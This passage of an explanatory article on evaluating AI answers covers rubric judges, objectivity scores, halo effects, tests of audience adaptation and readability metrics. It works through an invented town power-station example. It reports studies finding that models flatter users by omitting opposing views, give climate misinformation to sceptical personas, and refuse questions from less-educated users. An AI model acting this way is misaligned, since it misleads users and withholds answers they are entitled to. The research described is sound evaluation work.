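| Coherence | Whether it is consistent and flows well |

Breadth can still affect two of these scores. One of the benchmark's questions is how new approaches to nuclear waste compare on safety, cost and public acceptance. An answer that left out public acceptance should score lower on relevance, because the question explicitly includes it, and perhaps on conciseness, because the answer would lack an important point.

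The town's question includes no specific angles, so an answer that left some out would be less likely to lose points. A sound engineering answer about turbines, batteries and the grid connection could get full marks on all seven dimensions without mentioning household bills or fishing boats. The rubric suits Chebbi and Kolade's purpose, which was to find out whether extra training made a model better at technical questions, but it would be a poor basis for choosing a model to advise the council.

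### Multiple perspectives under the name of objectivity

A rubric can also score viewpoints under a criterion other than breadth. In *Super Research*, Dong, You and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 300 difficult research questions, some of which require more than 100 searches. As a baseline for their own method, they wrote a simple prompt for a judge to give five scores from 0 to 10. The judge scores breadth by whether a report covers all the necessary aspects and sub-topics. Viewpoints count towards objectivity, where the question is "Does it provide multiple perspectives on controversial issues?"

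The breadth score corresponds roughly to angles and the objectivity score to viewpoints, and it is useful to keep them separate. The three-sentence answer about the power station might score fairly well on breadth, but it should score badly on objectivity because it presents nobody's position. The name "objectivity" is misleading, though, because a report can score well by describing six viewpoints even if it uses loaded language about five of them, and readers will probably assume that a high score means the report is fair.

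The benchmark's main objectivity score measures something else. For a disputed issue, Dong and colleagues define a thesis and an antithesis, and use a graph of facts and conclusions from earlier research to set how much support each deserves, from 0 to 10. A model then rates how much support each side gets in the report. The score depends on the difference:

*error* = |report's support for thesis − deserved support| + |report's support for antithesis − deserved support|

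*objectivity* = 100 − 5 × *error*, with a minimum of 0

Suppose the thesis is that the wind farm would lower household bills, the antithesis is that it would raise them, and the evidence supports them at 6 and 5. A report that argues strongly for lower bills and barely mentions the debt might get 9 and 2. The error is 3 + 3 = 6, so objectivity is 70. Adding the view that the town should wait for cheaper batteries would not change the score, because the formula covers only two sides. The score measures whether a report weighs those sides according to the evidence, which is valuable but different from breadth.

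The published results are also hard to interpret. A report rated 5 for both sides would score at least 50, since neither rating could be more than 5 points off. Yet the 12 systems that Dong and colleagues tested averaged only 30 to 37. Either the reports' support for each side was typically more than 6 points off, or the scoring includes a step that the formula leaves out, such as giving zero to reports that don't discuss the issue. The scores also differ little between systems. The system that found the least required content (10%) scored 31 for objectivity, and the one that found the most (33%) scored 35.

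### Mention against substance

A judge that gives credit for naming a perspective will reward the three-sentence answer. DEER's separate scores for coverage and quality seem designed to prevent this, but averaging them weakens the protection. An answer that scored 9 for including the three angles and 1 for how well it treated them would average 5. DEER's score descriptions offer some protection, because they place superficial treatment of a requirement in the lowest band for coverage. A judge that applied this strictly would give the answer a low coverage score too.

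A simple alternative is to give credit only for perspectives supported by a reason. The judge could copy out the sentence that gives the reason for each perspective, and score the item as zero if it can't find one. "Bills would rise because the town would have to repay the cost of the turbines" would count, but "It would also affect the local economy" would score zero because it gives no reason for or against the wind farm. Copying out the sentence also lets a person check the judge's work quickly.

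Dong and colleagues tested whether a judge's scores change correctly when a report loses or gains facts. They took 120 reports and had a language model remove one to three facts from each, or add one to three that were missing. A judge that rated breadth and depth from 0 to 10, without a list of what the report should contain, changed its score in the right direction in only 15–22% of cases. Scores based on matching the report against the research graph changed in the right direction in 57–80% of cases.

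The comparison favours the graph because the added facts came from it. A judge can also reasonably give a long report the same score after it loses one fact. But this insensitivity would be a problem for the town. If an editor deletes the only paragraph on fishing from a 20-page report, the skippers' objection is gone, and a judge that rates the report as a whole may well give it the same breadth score.

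Padding seems to be less of a problem, at least with a detailed rubric. Han and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and score across 800 reports (−0.02), and the same was true within most individual tasks.

### When one impression affects every score

A judge's scores on a rubric with seven criteria may not be independent of one another. The judge may give an answer higher scores for accuracy and breadth because it reads well. Psychologists call this the halo effect. The ratings in Stray and colleagues' study suggest that people are prone to it too.

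Chebbi and Kolade compared model judges with human experts on 118 answers and concluded that one judge, GPT-4.1 mini, rewards answers that sound plausible and read well. On average, it scored correctness about 1.7 points higher than the experts did. When one answer confidently gave a wrong figure for the energy storage that the world added in 2022, the experts scored its correctness at 0.5 out of 10, and GPT-4.1 mini scored it at 9. This evidence is indirect, since a judge that didn't know the right figure would make the same mistake. Claude Sonnet 4 scored closer to the experts.

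DEER's results are compatible with a halo effect too. In the averages that Han and colleagues publish for 16 systems, ethics, which includes perspective balance, has a correlation of 0.91 with analytical soundness and 0.77 even with format and style. These correlations are suspiciously high, since a well-formatted report isn't necessarily balanced. But they don't prove that impressions of one criterion affected the scores on another, because stronger systems may simply do better at everything.

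Liu and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of reports without giving them the original rubrics. GPT-4.1 picked the report that the rubrics had favoured in 92% of 160 pairs, which suggests that an overall impression often leads to the same choice as detailed criteria. However, they had kept only pairs with a consistent winner. For pairs from DeepResearch Bench, at least three of the four dimensions had to favour the same report as the average score. This rule would often exclude reports that are well written but narrow, for which a separate breadth score matters most.

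An evaluator can test for leakage directly by changing one property of an answer at a time. For the power station, this would take four versions of the same answer:

| Version | Viewpoints | Writing | Expected breadth score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All six | Polished | High |
| B | All six | Clumsy but clear | High |
| C | Only the three for replacement | Polished | Low |
| D | Only the three for replacement | Clumsy but clear | Low |

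If A scores much higher than B, the judge is counting good writing as breadth. If A and C get similar scores, the judge isn't detecting that half of the viewpoints are missing. In either case, the evaluator could ask for the breadth score in a separate request, so that the judge doesn't rate style at the same time, then rerun the four versions.

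## Setting up a test of audience adaptation

A breadth score is the same whoever reads the answer, so it can't measure whether a model suits its answers to its readers. To test this, an evaluator has to describe several kinds of reader, have the model write an answer for each, and ask readers of every kind to rate all the answers.

### Describing the reader

A job title describes a reader only vaguely. An "executive" could be the head of the cold-storage business, who worries about the freezers, or the head of a turbine manufacturer, who wants to know when the council will choose a supplier. A model given only the title lacks this information and may rely on a stereotype.

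In *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation*, Fichtel, Prange and Wachsmuth (2026) had small models explain general topics to eleven groups, such as philosophers and game developers. When a prompt named game developers as the readers, one model explained DNA much as a textbook would, then added a sentence about genetics in games. When the researchers also adjusted the model's internal activity to make it write more like developers, it produced program code for a "DNA" class and explained no biology. With a gentler adjustment, it compared genes to the functions in a game, then gave advice on commenting code. All three answers reflect the profession, but nobody had specified why a game developer would want to know about DNA.

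A more useful description covers what readers know, what they must decide and what they can act on:

| | Engineer at the grid company | Policymaker on the town council | Executive of the cold-storage business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows | How grids and batteries work, but little about the town's finances | The town's budget and residents' complaints, but no engineering | What the firm pays for power and what spoiled stock would cost |
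| Must decide | How much backup capacity to recommend | How to vote, and what conditions to attach | Whether to buy a backup generator |
| Can act on | Battery size and connection requirements | Planning conditions, help with bills, compensation for boats | Equipment and the firm's electricity contract |

A reader's needs also depend on their task. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, treat policymaking as a way of processing information when attention is scarce, and divide it into collecting, interpreting and synthesising information, and drafting policy. A councillor still collecting evidence needs to know where the gaps are, while one drafting conditions for the developer needs exact wording. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) similarly classifies climate questions by what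 the user wants to achieve as well as by topic. It allows several aims per question, because the same person may want both an evaluation and advice.

An evaluator can turn each column of the table into a prompt:

> I run a cold-storage business in the town. I know what we pay for electricity, but I have no engineering training. I have to decide this year whether to buy a backup generator. Should the town replace its gas-fired power station with offshore wind and batteries?

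The descriptions should be about equally long, contain no opinions and end with the same question. They should also avoid details that would change the answer for reasons unrelated to the reader. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models 50 safety questions on behalf of different users. Answers to patients included a safety warning 99% of the time, compared with 91% for users who gave no identity. But the patient's introduction was "I'm a patient who was just prescribed this", even before questions about ladders and grease fires, and the mention of a prescription alone may have prompted the extra warnings. Similarly, an executive who mentions last winter's blackout might get a longer passage on reliability than one who doesn't.

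### What should change and what should stay

A model shouldn't get credit for changing its answer when nothing relevant has changed. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026), in *CONTEXTADAPT*, use the term "calibrated contextual adaptation" for behaviour that changes when the relevant rule changes and otherwise stays the same. They tested how 12 models applied honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security, where professional codes set different rules. In one experiment, they raised the stakes of a scenario, but not enough to change the professional rule. The models' scores for appropriate action still differed by an average of 10.3 points between low and high stakes.

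The same approach works for audiences if the evaluator decides beforehand what each reader's description should affect. For the power station, four things should change:

| | Engineer | Policymaker | Executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | Technical terms without definitions | Everyday words and planning terms | Everyday words and business terms |
| Detail | Battery duration, connection limits | Bills, jobs, who gains and who loses | Length of power cuts, price of electricity |
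| Order | Reliability first | Effects on residents first | Risk to the business first |
| Recommended action | Study the record of calm spells | Ask who would pay for backup power | Compare a generator's cost with the value of the stock |

The facts, the uncertainty about them and the viewpoints that bear on the decision should stay. Suppose the best estimate is that the batteries would run out in a calm spell about once in ten years, and the weather record is compatible with anything from once in five to once in twenty. The engineer's version might put it like this:

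> Lulls exceeding storage duration have an estimated return period of 10 years (plausible range 5–20). Specify backup capacity accordingly.

And the executive's version like this:

> About once in ten years, the wind would stay calm for longer than the batteries could last. This could happen as often as once in five years or as rarely as once in twenty. Unless the town arranges backup power, your freezers would need their own.

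The two passages share almost no phrases, but they give the same estimate and range. A version for the executive that read "This would happen only once in ten years, so your stock is safe" would be shorter and easier to read, but it would drop the uncertainty and add an unsupported reassurance.

Viewpoints are harder to hold constant, since an executive may not care about seabirds. The objection about the birds still matters to the decision, because a dispute over them could delay the wind farm and with it the need for a generator. The executive's version can cover the objection in one sentence at the end. Scoring every version's coverage against the same reference list will show whether any version left it out.

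An evaluator can also add details that should not affect the answer, such as the engineer's age or favourite football team. If these change the estimate or remove a viewpoint, the model is adapting its answer to details unrelated to the reader's needs.

### The crossed design

In a crossed design, every audience rates every version, including those written for other people. Raters shouldn't know which version the model wrote for them. These are invented average ratings from 1 to 5 for how useful each version is:

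| Version written for | Engineers' rating | Policymakers' rating | Executives' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | **4.2** | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Policymakers | 3.1 | **4.0** | 3.7 |
| Executives | 2.5 | 3.5 | **3.9** |

The bold ratings on the diagonal are matched, meaning that the readers rated the version written for them. The other six are mismatched. The gain from adaptation is the difference between the two averages:

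*matched* = (4.2 + 4.0 + 3.9) ÷ 3 = 4.03

*mismatched* = (3.0 + 2.8 + 3.1 + 3.7 + 2.5 + 3.5) ÷ 6 = 3.10

*gain* = 4.03 − 3.10 = 0.93

Much of the gain of almost a full point comes from the engineers. They rated their own version 1.40 points above the average of the other two, compared with 0.75 for policymakers and 0.65 for executives. Executives rated their own version (3.9) only slightly higher than the policymakers' version (3.7). If the test had included only executives and policymakers, and only the versions written for them, the gain would have been 0.35.

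We can't tell why from the ratings alone. The model may have written two similar answers, or the executives may have found the policymakers' concerns about bills and backup power relevant to their own decision. Reading the two versions side by side would help determine which explanation is right. If these readers need the same information, one version would be enough for both.

Comparing matched with mismatched ratings cancels out differences in general quality. Suppose the model had written the policymakers' version more clearly, and every audience rated it 0.6 points higher. One of the three matched ratings would rise by 0.6, which raises the matched average by 0.2. Two of the six mismatched ratings would also rise by 0.6, which raises the mismatched average by 0.2. The gain would still be 0.93. A strict audience doesn't affect the gain either, because each audience also gives one matched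 rating and two mismatched ones. The cancellation fails only if ratings reach an end of the scale. For example, a rating of 4.9 can't rise by 0.6.

A simpler test, in which readers compare their tailored version with a general answer, lacks this protection. Sadi and colleagues also asked their five models 50 medical questions, and the answers averaged 188 words when the user gave no identity, 259 for a patient and 268 for a physician. The patients' and physicians' answers didn't differ reliably in length. If raters prefer longer answers, they might prefer both of these to the general one, and the evaluator would mistake the models' tendency to write more for any described user for adaptation to a particular audience. An extra version for someone who says only "I live in the town" would serve as a control.

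*Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) similarly separates general preference from suitability. Human evaluators preferred messages by language models to messages by people in 66% of trials, which indicates only that they liked the models' writing better. The researchers therefore also tested whether evaluators preferred a message written for the stated goal to one written for a different goal. Evaluators chose the message written for the stated goal 15.9% above the baseline rate when people wrote the messages and 25.0% above it when models did, so the models' messages were also better suited to their goals.

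The gain doesn't measure how good the answers are. If all three audiences rated one general answer 4.5, adapting it would have no demonstrated benefit, but it would still serve every audience better than any answer in the table. An evaluator should include a general answer in the test and publish the full table along with the gain.

### Movement is not fidelity

Some tests of adaptation measure only whether an answer has changed in a recognisable way. *S³-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for scientific voice assistants, includes an "Audience Adaptation" score, for which a model judge infers the user's academic background from how the style of the assistant's replies changes over a conversation. Four human annotators tried the same task on 400 conversations and agreed with the judge 81% of the time on average. When they disagreed, they were usually only one level of education apart. This suggests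 that the judge recognises roughly the same signals as people. But the score doesn't distinguish clear replies from patronising ones, because both can be recognisable as written for a beginner.

Fichtel and colleagues found that explanations can be recognisably tailored to a group without being more useful to it. They trained a program to estimate the likelihood that an explanation was tailored to a given group. For one small model, their method raised this score from 0.13 to 0.44, while a score for factual accuracy fell from 0.32 to 0.23. Nine biologists, philosophers and game developers then rated explanations on a five-point scale. The adapted explanations scored higher for tailoring than those from a simple prompt (4.17 against 3.12) but no higher for helpfulness (3.64 against 4.03). Each expert saw only explanations meant for their own group, so we can't tell from the study whether a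 philosopher would have found the biologists' version just as useful.

Wu and Bodhwani propose a formula that separates movement from fidelity, which is how closely the model matches the target group:

*Δ* = *D*(*P*₀, *H*) − *D*(*P*₁, *H*)

Here *H* is the distribution of answers that people in the group give, *P*₀ is the model's distribution without a description of the group, and *P*₁ is its distribution with one. *D* measures the distance between two distributions. *Δ* is positive if the description brought the model's answers closer to the group's, and negative if it moved them further away.

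Suppose a survey asks policymakers which topic a briefing on the power station should start with, and an evaluator records how often two models start with each topic. Without a description of the reader, both models behave the same way:

| First topic | Policymakers' choice | Both models, no reader described | Model A, for policymakers | Model B, for policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household bills | 50% | 30% | 10% | 45% |
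| Reliability | 20% | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| Jobs | 30% | 20% | 80% | 30% |

A common choice for *D* is half the sum of the absolute differences. Before the description, both models are (0.20 + 0.30 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.30 from the policymakers. Afterwards, Model A is 0.50 away and Model B is 0.05 away, so *Δ* is −0.20 for A and 0.25 for B. A test that rewarded distance moved from the starting point would have ranked Model A first (0.60, compared with 0.25 for B), even though it moved towards a caricature of politicians who care only about jobs.

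The formula needs both the initial and the final distance to each group. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) measured movement and final distance, but not initial distance. They gave models questions from a German survey of environmental attitudes and placed the answers on two scales from 0 to 10, one for emotional concern and one for beliefs about environmental issues. Three models also answered after introductions such as "I am a CFO". Across six professional roles, these introductions moved GPT-5.2's answers by an average of 0.74 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 1.93. When the introduction instead described one of five groups from the survey, the models' answers were 1.95 to 2.29 points from that group's real position. Without the initial distances, these figures don't establish whether the answers had moved closer to the group's position.

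Kunkel and colleagues also tested steering with the prompt "You are a CFO", which tells the model to play the executive. GPT-5.2's stated attitudes moved further when it played a role itself (1.28 points on average) than when the user claimed the role (0.74), while Claude's moved slightly less (1.68 compared with 1.93). Both models therefore changed their stated attitudes with the reader's role, even when they weren't asked to play it. A model could reasonably change the examples or the order for an executive, but it has no obvious reason to express a different level of concern about the environment.

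For many roles, nobody has surveyed the group, or a survey would be the wrong standard. Wu and Bodhwani say that fidelity to such a role needs evidence suited to it. For the executive, this could be whether actual executives rate the version written for them above the others, as in the crossed design. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend including questions on which groups barely differ, where a description of the group should leave the answers largely unchanged. If a model's answers show engineers and policymakers disagreeing over whether the gas station emits carbon dioxide, the model is exaggerating the difference between them.

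### When adaptation becomes flattery

The recommended action can legitimately depend on the reader, since advice to give up flying is of little use to someone who never flies. In *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026), a study of 1,201 people concerned about the climate, only a model that personalised its advice increased both knowledge of which actions matter and intentions to take them, though it improved knowledge no more than a web search did.

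An answer can suit a reader's priorities without changing its content to please her. Suppose a councillor tells the model that lower bills are her priority. Starting with bills would help her decide. Reducing the estimate of the town's debt, or leaving out the calm spells because they might mean paying for backup power, would only please her. An evaluator can test for this by keeping the reader's role the same and changing her opinion. A councillor who favours the wind farm and one who opposes it should get the same estimates, ranges and viewpoints, even if the answers start in different places. In PluralEval's test with stated beliefs, models often failed this check by leaving out opposing views.

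Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated the effects of who users are from the effects of what they say they think. They wrote 450 short news items with evidence for both sides of a US policy dispute. In one, stricter air-quality rules lead to 22% more investment in renewable energy projects but raise manufacturers' compliance costs by 12%. Thirteen models commented on each item with no information about the user, with a political profile, with a stated opinion, or with both. A panel of three model judges then looked for signs of bias:

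| What the model knew about the user | Left out one side's facts or arguments | Treated one position as the only defensible one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% | 18% |
| Political profile | 20% | 30% |
| Opinion | 28% | 38% |
| Both | 39% | 49% |

The prompt asked for an opinion piece, which probably made the responses more one-sided than a request for a briefing would have. But it did so in all four conditions, so this doesn't explain the increase from 9% to 39%. Another limitation is that the judges' ratings of political stance correlated only moderately with people's ratings (0.63) in a check of 100 responses.

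The more a model's answers changed in response to a profile, the less they tended to change in response to a stated opinion (rank correlation −0.76). A test that used only stated opinions would therefore miss some of the models most prone to stereotyping.

These profiles described political groups, such as "Committed Conservatives", so they made the user's politics almost explicit. Other personal details may matter less. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that two models mirrored users' political views more when they could accurately infer those views from earlier conversations, while demographic details had no significant effect. In the town's test, telling the model only that the user is an executive may be fairly harmless, but including a long chat history in which the executive complains about green taxes may not be.

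### Climate questions

Models can also infer a person's views on climate from their opinions on other subjects. The campaign group Global Witness tested this during the COP30 climate conference (*AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas*, 2025). Its investigators introduced themselves to three chatbots either as someone who trusted scientists and mainstream media or as someone who distrusted scientists, thought vaccines were dangerous and preferred online influencers. Neither introduction mentioned climate. The investigators then asked the same seven questions in both roles.

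Meta AI gave both users much the same information. Grok gave the first user reasonable climate information but told the second user that the climate crisis was uncertain, and recommended people known for spreading climate misinformation as "truth-tellers". It also attributed a forecast of food shortages under net-zero policies to a UN agency, but the investigators could not find that forecast.

ChatGPT's replies were more borderline. It told the distrustful user that energy efficiency can make economic sense even for someone who doubts the mainstream view of climate change, which is a reasonable way to adapt an argument. It also recommended some climate sceptics, though it warned that scientists dispute many of their claims. But it listed whether the sky is getting warmer among the questions behind the conference, which presents a settled fact as open. The report describes only single examples,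 so it shows that these failures occur but not how often.

Models don't always give way to a sceptical user. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, asked three small open models about climate change, vaccines and evolution, and varied how sceptical the user was. None retreated into false balance on climate. When the user was strongly sceptical, Llama's answers used phrases asserting the scientific consensus almost three times as often, while Mistral's answers hardly changed. Llama was still responding to the user's opinion, but by pushing back. But on vaccines, its rebuttals of myths became weaker under the same pressure.

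Over five turns of growing scepticism about climate, Llama also began to correct myths more firmly (up 0.50) but state established facts less firmly (down 0.38). Because these changes largely offset each other, its average score for assertiveness barely moved, from 2.63 to 2.54. An evaluator who wants to know how a model would treat a sceptical councillor should therefore continue the conversation past the first answer and score facts and corrections separately.

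### Education and language

A reader's education can affect whether a model's answer is correct. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions with short biographies of the person asking. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for users with little education and for non-native English speakers than without a biography. Claude Opus also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from users with both traits, compared with 3.6% without a biography. One refusal included the statement that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences".

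Developers have since replaced these models, and the effect doesn't always run in the same direction. In the more recent test on quitting smoking, it was mostly the self-described experts who received fewer core facts. Multiple-choice questions are a good test for either problem because the right answer doesn't depend on who asks.

A crossed design may not reveal this kind of failure. A resident who knows little about electricity can judge whether an answer is clear, but probably not whether it leaves out the calm spells or understates the cost of batteries. Readers might even prefer a version that does so. The evaluator should therefore check each version against the same list of facts, ranges and viewpoints before anyone rates it.

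## Scoring how well an answer suits its audience

Suppose a model has written versions of its answer for the engineer, the councillor and the executive, and all of them contain the required facts and viewpoints. The evaluator still has to score how well each version suits its reader. The easiest method is to count words and syllables. It takes a little more effort to compare each version with texts that people wrote for the same audience, or to have a model judge read it as a member of that audience would. Evidence from the readers themselves is the strongest, but it takes the most effort to collect.

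### Counting words and syllables

The Flesch-Kincaid grade level estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs to follow a text. It depends on only two averages:

*grade* = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

For a text with 20 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word, the calculation is:

*grade* = 0.39 × 20 + 11.8 × 1.6 − 15.59 = 7.80 + 18.88 − 15.59 = 11.09

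The text has a reading grade of about 11.1, so a 16-year-old should be able to read it. A computer can calculate this grade for thousands of answers in seconds, which makes it easy to find a version for residents that has many forty-word sentences.

But the formula ignores what the words mean. An engineer might write:

> The grid can lose sync if a big load trips. We then shed load by zone.

These two sentences contain 16 words of one syllable each, so their grade is −0.7, easier than a first-grade reading book. Few residents would know that "shed load" means cutting off some customers on purpose. Now compare a sentence that any resident could understand:

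> Electricity would probably become more expensive.

This has 15 syllables in six words and a grade of about 16, the last year of a university degree. The formula also gives "Bills would rise" and "Bills would fall" the same grade, although they can't both be right.

Real texts show the same problem. In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, the model Gemma explained medical predictions to three audiences. Its texts for data scientists had an average reading grade of 8.5 and its texts for patients 10.4, so the technical texts scored as easier to read.

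*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight readability formulas with people's ratings of plain-language summaries. Most of the formulas, including Flesch-Kincaid, correlated poorly with the ratings. Language models did better, partly because they took account of how much background knowledge a summary required, but even the best had a correlation of only 0.56. A very high grade level from a formula is therefore a good reason to recheck an answer, but a low one is weak evidence that the answer suits its audience.

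### Comparing the answer with texts for the same audience

A policy brief is a short article that explains a scientific study to policymakers. In *Sci2Pol*, Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025) collected 85 briefs from journals such as *Nature Energy* and *Nature Climate Change*. The scientists who carried out each study also wrote its brief. The resulting benchmark, Sci2Pol-Bench, has 18 tasks. In the hardest, a model reads the original paper and writes the whole brief.

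An obvious way to score the result is to measure its similarity to the scientists' brief. Two common measures are ROUGE, which counts shared words and phrases, and BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare words by meaning. Wu and colleagues tested BERTScore by deleting more and more of a brief that a model had written about central banks and climate risk:

| What was left of the model's brief | BERTScore |
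|---|---|
| Everything | 0.864 |
| All but the policy implications | 0.867 |
| Title, policy problem and findings | 0.869 |
| Title and policy problem | 0.849 |
| Title only | 0.826 |

Removing the policy implications, probably the part a policymaker needs most, slightly raised the score. ROUGE had the opposite weakness, because it penalized rewording that kept the meaning. When the researchers reworded the scientists' own list of implications, the overlap with the original was only 0.41 for single words and 0.16 for pairs of words, where 1 would be a perfect match. Both faults are serious, though each test used a single brief, so the size of these effects could differ with other briefs.

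The researchers therefore had a model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, score the briefs with a rubric. For a whole brief, the rubric covers depth of context, unsupported claims, readability and tone, and whether a policymaker could act on the advice. The last criterion catches unusable advice, which similarity scores can easily miss. For example, one paper found that attempts to remove fossil fuel subsidies fail more than 90% of the time. The scientists' brief advised governments to concentrate on the most damaging fuels, especially coal. A small Gemma model advised them to reconsider their approaches and build public support, which looks like policy advice but which a minister would struggle to act on.

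Grok 3 scored highest among the models for whole briefs, with 89.6 out of 100, and GPT-4o scored 68.9. Two people from universities wrote briefs on three of the papers and scored 93.5 and 95.1. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the gap between models and people may have closed.

Training a model on texts written for an audience doesn't necessarily make all its writing suit that audience. Wu and colleagues trained a larger Gemma model on 639 policy documents that another model had reworked into briefs. Its score for whole briefs rose from 80.9 to 83.7, but its score for sections on research methods fell from 88.1 to 67.3. Those sections score higher if they have a clear purpose, a suitable level of technical detail and explanations of terms.

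These briefs are also limited as reference texts because they reflect what scientists thought policymakers needed. A model that matched them perfectly would repeat any misjudgements the scientists made.

### Asking a model to judge for the audience

A model judge can assess an answer without a reference text. For the power station, the evaluator might use this prompt:

> You run a cold-storage business and have no engineering training. You must decide whether to buy a backup generator. Score this answer from 1 to 5 for how well it helps you decide, and list anything you could not follow.

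Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Today's LLMs Ready to Explain Well-Being Concepts?*, used a more detailed version of this approach. Ten models explained 2,194 concepts from mental, physical and social well-being, once for the general public and once for domain experts, which produced 43,880 explanations. Two model judges scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on five criteria, four of which depended on the audience:

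| General public | Domain experts |
|---|---|
| Accurate definition | Accurate definition |
| Everyday language | Professional terminology |
| Brevity | Depth and nuance |
| Examples and analogies | Limitations and controversies |
| Practical advice | References to research |

All ten models had lower average scores for experts than for the public. The gap was small for the best models (DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.10 for experts and 4.25 for the public) and usually larger for the small models (Qwen3 8B scored 2.62 for experts and 2.98 for the public).

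These averages don't establish that the models serve experts worse, because citing research may be harder than giving an example. Accuracy is the only criterion that both audiences share, and it fell from 4.72 for public answers to 3.41 for expert answers with DeepSeek-V3, and from 4.73 to 3.72 with o4-mini. Accuracy makes up a fifth of the average, so these drops are enough to explain the whole gap for both models. On the other four criteria, their expert answers must have scored about as well as their public ones, or slightly better.

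Jiang and colleagues conclude that models are more likely to invent or distort details when they write for experts. They may be right, but the judges measured accuracy by comparing each definition with Wikipedia and a dictionary, so they may have given low scores to accurate definitions that differ from those sources. For example, an explanation of burnout for psychologists might begin with the dispute over whether it differs from depression. This would be accurate and useful, but further from a dictionary entry than "exhaustion caused by long-term stress". Specialists would have to check a sample of the low-scoring definitions to find out whether they contain errors. The judges also agreed less with human annotators on the expert explanations, so those scores deserve more caution.

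### Scoring faithfulness separately

An answer can suit its audience and still misstate the evidence. *Who Are You Explaining To?* measures the two properties separately. It starts with a program that predicts whether a patient has diabetes or is at risk of a stroke, and uses a standard method called SHAP to calculate how far each factor, such as age or body mass index, pushed the prediction up or down. The paper's system, XstrAI, turns this fixed evidence into texts for clinicians, patients and data scientists. One model plans the text, a second writes it, and a third reviews it and can send it back.

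To score faithfulness, the researchers checked whether a text gave the right values for the factors, the right direction for each factor's effect and the right order of importance. To score suitability, they had three model judges rank texts from 14 versions of the competing systems for each audience. These are the results for XstrAI's patient texts and for those that the model Qwen wrote from one prompt naming patients as the readers:

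| | XstrAI | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' ranking for patients | 1st of 14 | 2nd of 14 |
| Values correct | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Directions correct | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Order correct | 0.79 | 0.96 |

The texts that the judges liked best for patients were also the least faithful. But two of the three low scores reflect deliberate choices, because XstrAI leaves raw values out of its patient texts and moves factors that patients can influence, such as body mass index, towards the front.

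The same explanation doesn't account for the low score for directions. Every other version scored at least 0.99, while XstrAI's patient texts got about three in ten directions wrong or stated them too unclearly for the model that extracted them. The system's reviewer caught one draft that listed hypertension among the reasons for predicting a stroke, when it had counted against that prediction, but the reviewer may have missed similar errors.

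An answer may change its emphasis to suit a different audience, but it should not contradict the facts. An evaluator should therefore set a minimum accuracy score for the facts that every version must keep, and compare suitability only among the answers that reach it. If the two scores were averaged, a pleasant style could make up for a factual error.

The judges also ranked every text for every audience. The texts XstrAI wrote for patients ranked first for patients but scored far below average for data scientists, so the judges were responding to the audience and not just to the quality of the writing.

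Fifteen people then rated XstrAI's texts for their own group. Each group had five members, who read six texts each and gave scores from 1 to 5:

| | Lay readers | Data scientists | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Useful | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Increased trust | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.1 |

The lay readers' rating of 4.2 was for the statement "I understood the factors influencing the model prediction." They saw only the text, so they couldn't tell if it reversed the direction of a factor's influence. All six texts may have been correct, but the rating isn't evidence of that. People didn't rate the competing systems' texts, so we can't tell whether they would have shared the judges' preference for XstrAI.

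### ELI-Why: do readers find the intended level?

Joshi, He and colleagues (2025), in *ELI-WHY*, combined text statistics with two studies of human readers. Their benchmark contains 13,392 questions such as "Why do leaves change color in the fall?" Four models answered them for adults with an elementary school, high school or graduate school education. These are the averages for GPT-4:

| | Elementary school | High school | Graduate school |
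|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 4.6 | 7.1 | 8.5 |
| Words per sentence | 18.4 | 19.2 | 20.0 |
| Words outside the 2,000 most common | 43% | 49% | 55% |
| Flesch reading ease (higher is easier) | 53.8 | 45.5 | 34.7 |
| Explanations of how something happens, not what it is for | 55% | 57% | 64% |

Every measure changes in the expected direction, but the explanations remain too similar. Flesch reading ease uses the same two averages as the Flesch-Kincaid grade, so we can convert one into the other. The three sets of explanations are at about grades 10, 12 and 13. The elementary school group typically covers material up to grade 4, so the explanations for these readers were about six grades too hard by this measure. Joshi and colleagues call this pattern, in which the scores differ but most fall between high school and college level, "interpretation collapse". A compact DeepSeek model showed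 the smallest difference, with explanations that scored 34.4 on reading ease for elementary school and 31.0 for graduate school.

In the first human study, participants acted as educators and judged which level an explanation suited, without knowing which level GPT-4 had aimed for. Three people judged each explanation, across 400 questions. The majority chose the intended level only about half the time, compared with a third for random guessing. Participants placed most explanations at high school level, which is consistent with the text statistics. They also placed some graduate explanations at elementary level and some elementary explanations at graduate level.

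For comparison, the researchers searched the web for explanations at each level for 40 questions, and participants recognised the intended level of 79% of these. This comparison somewhat favours the web texts, because their style alone could reveal the level. The graduate explanations came from journals and research papers, and the elementary ones came from a forum for simple explanations. The researchers had told GPT-4 to leave out ornamental wording, because it tended to add phrases about playing in the park to explanations for the least educated readers. Those phrases would have made the intended level easier to guess without making the explanation clearer.

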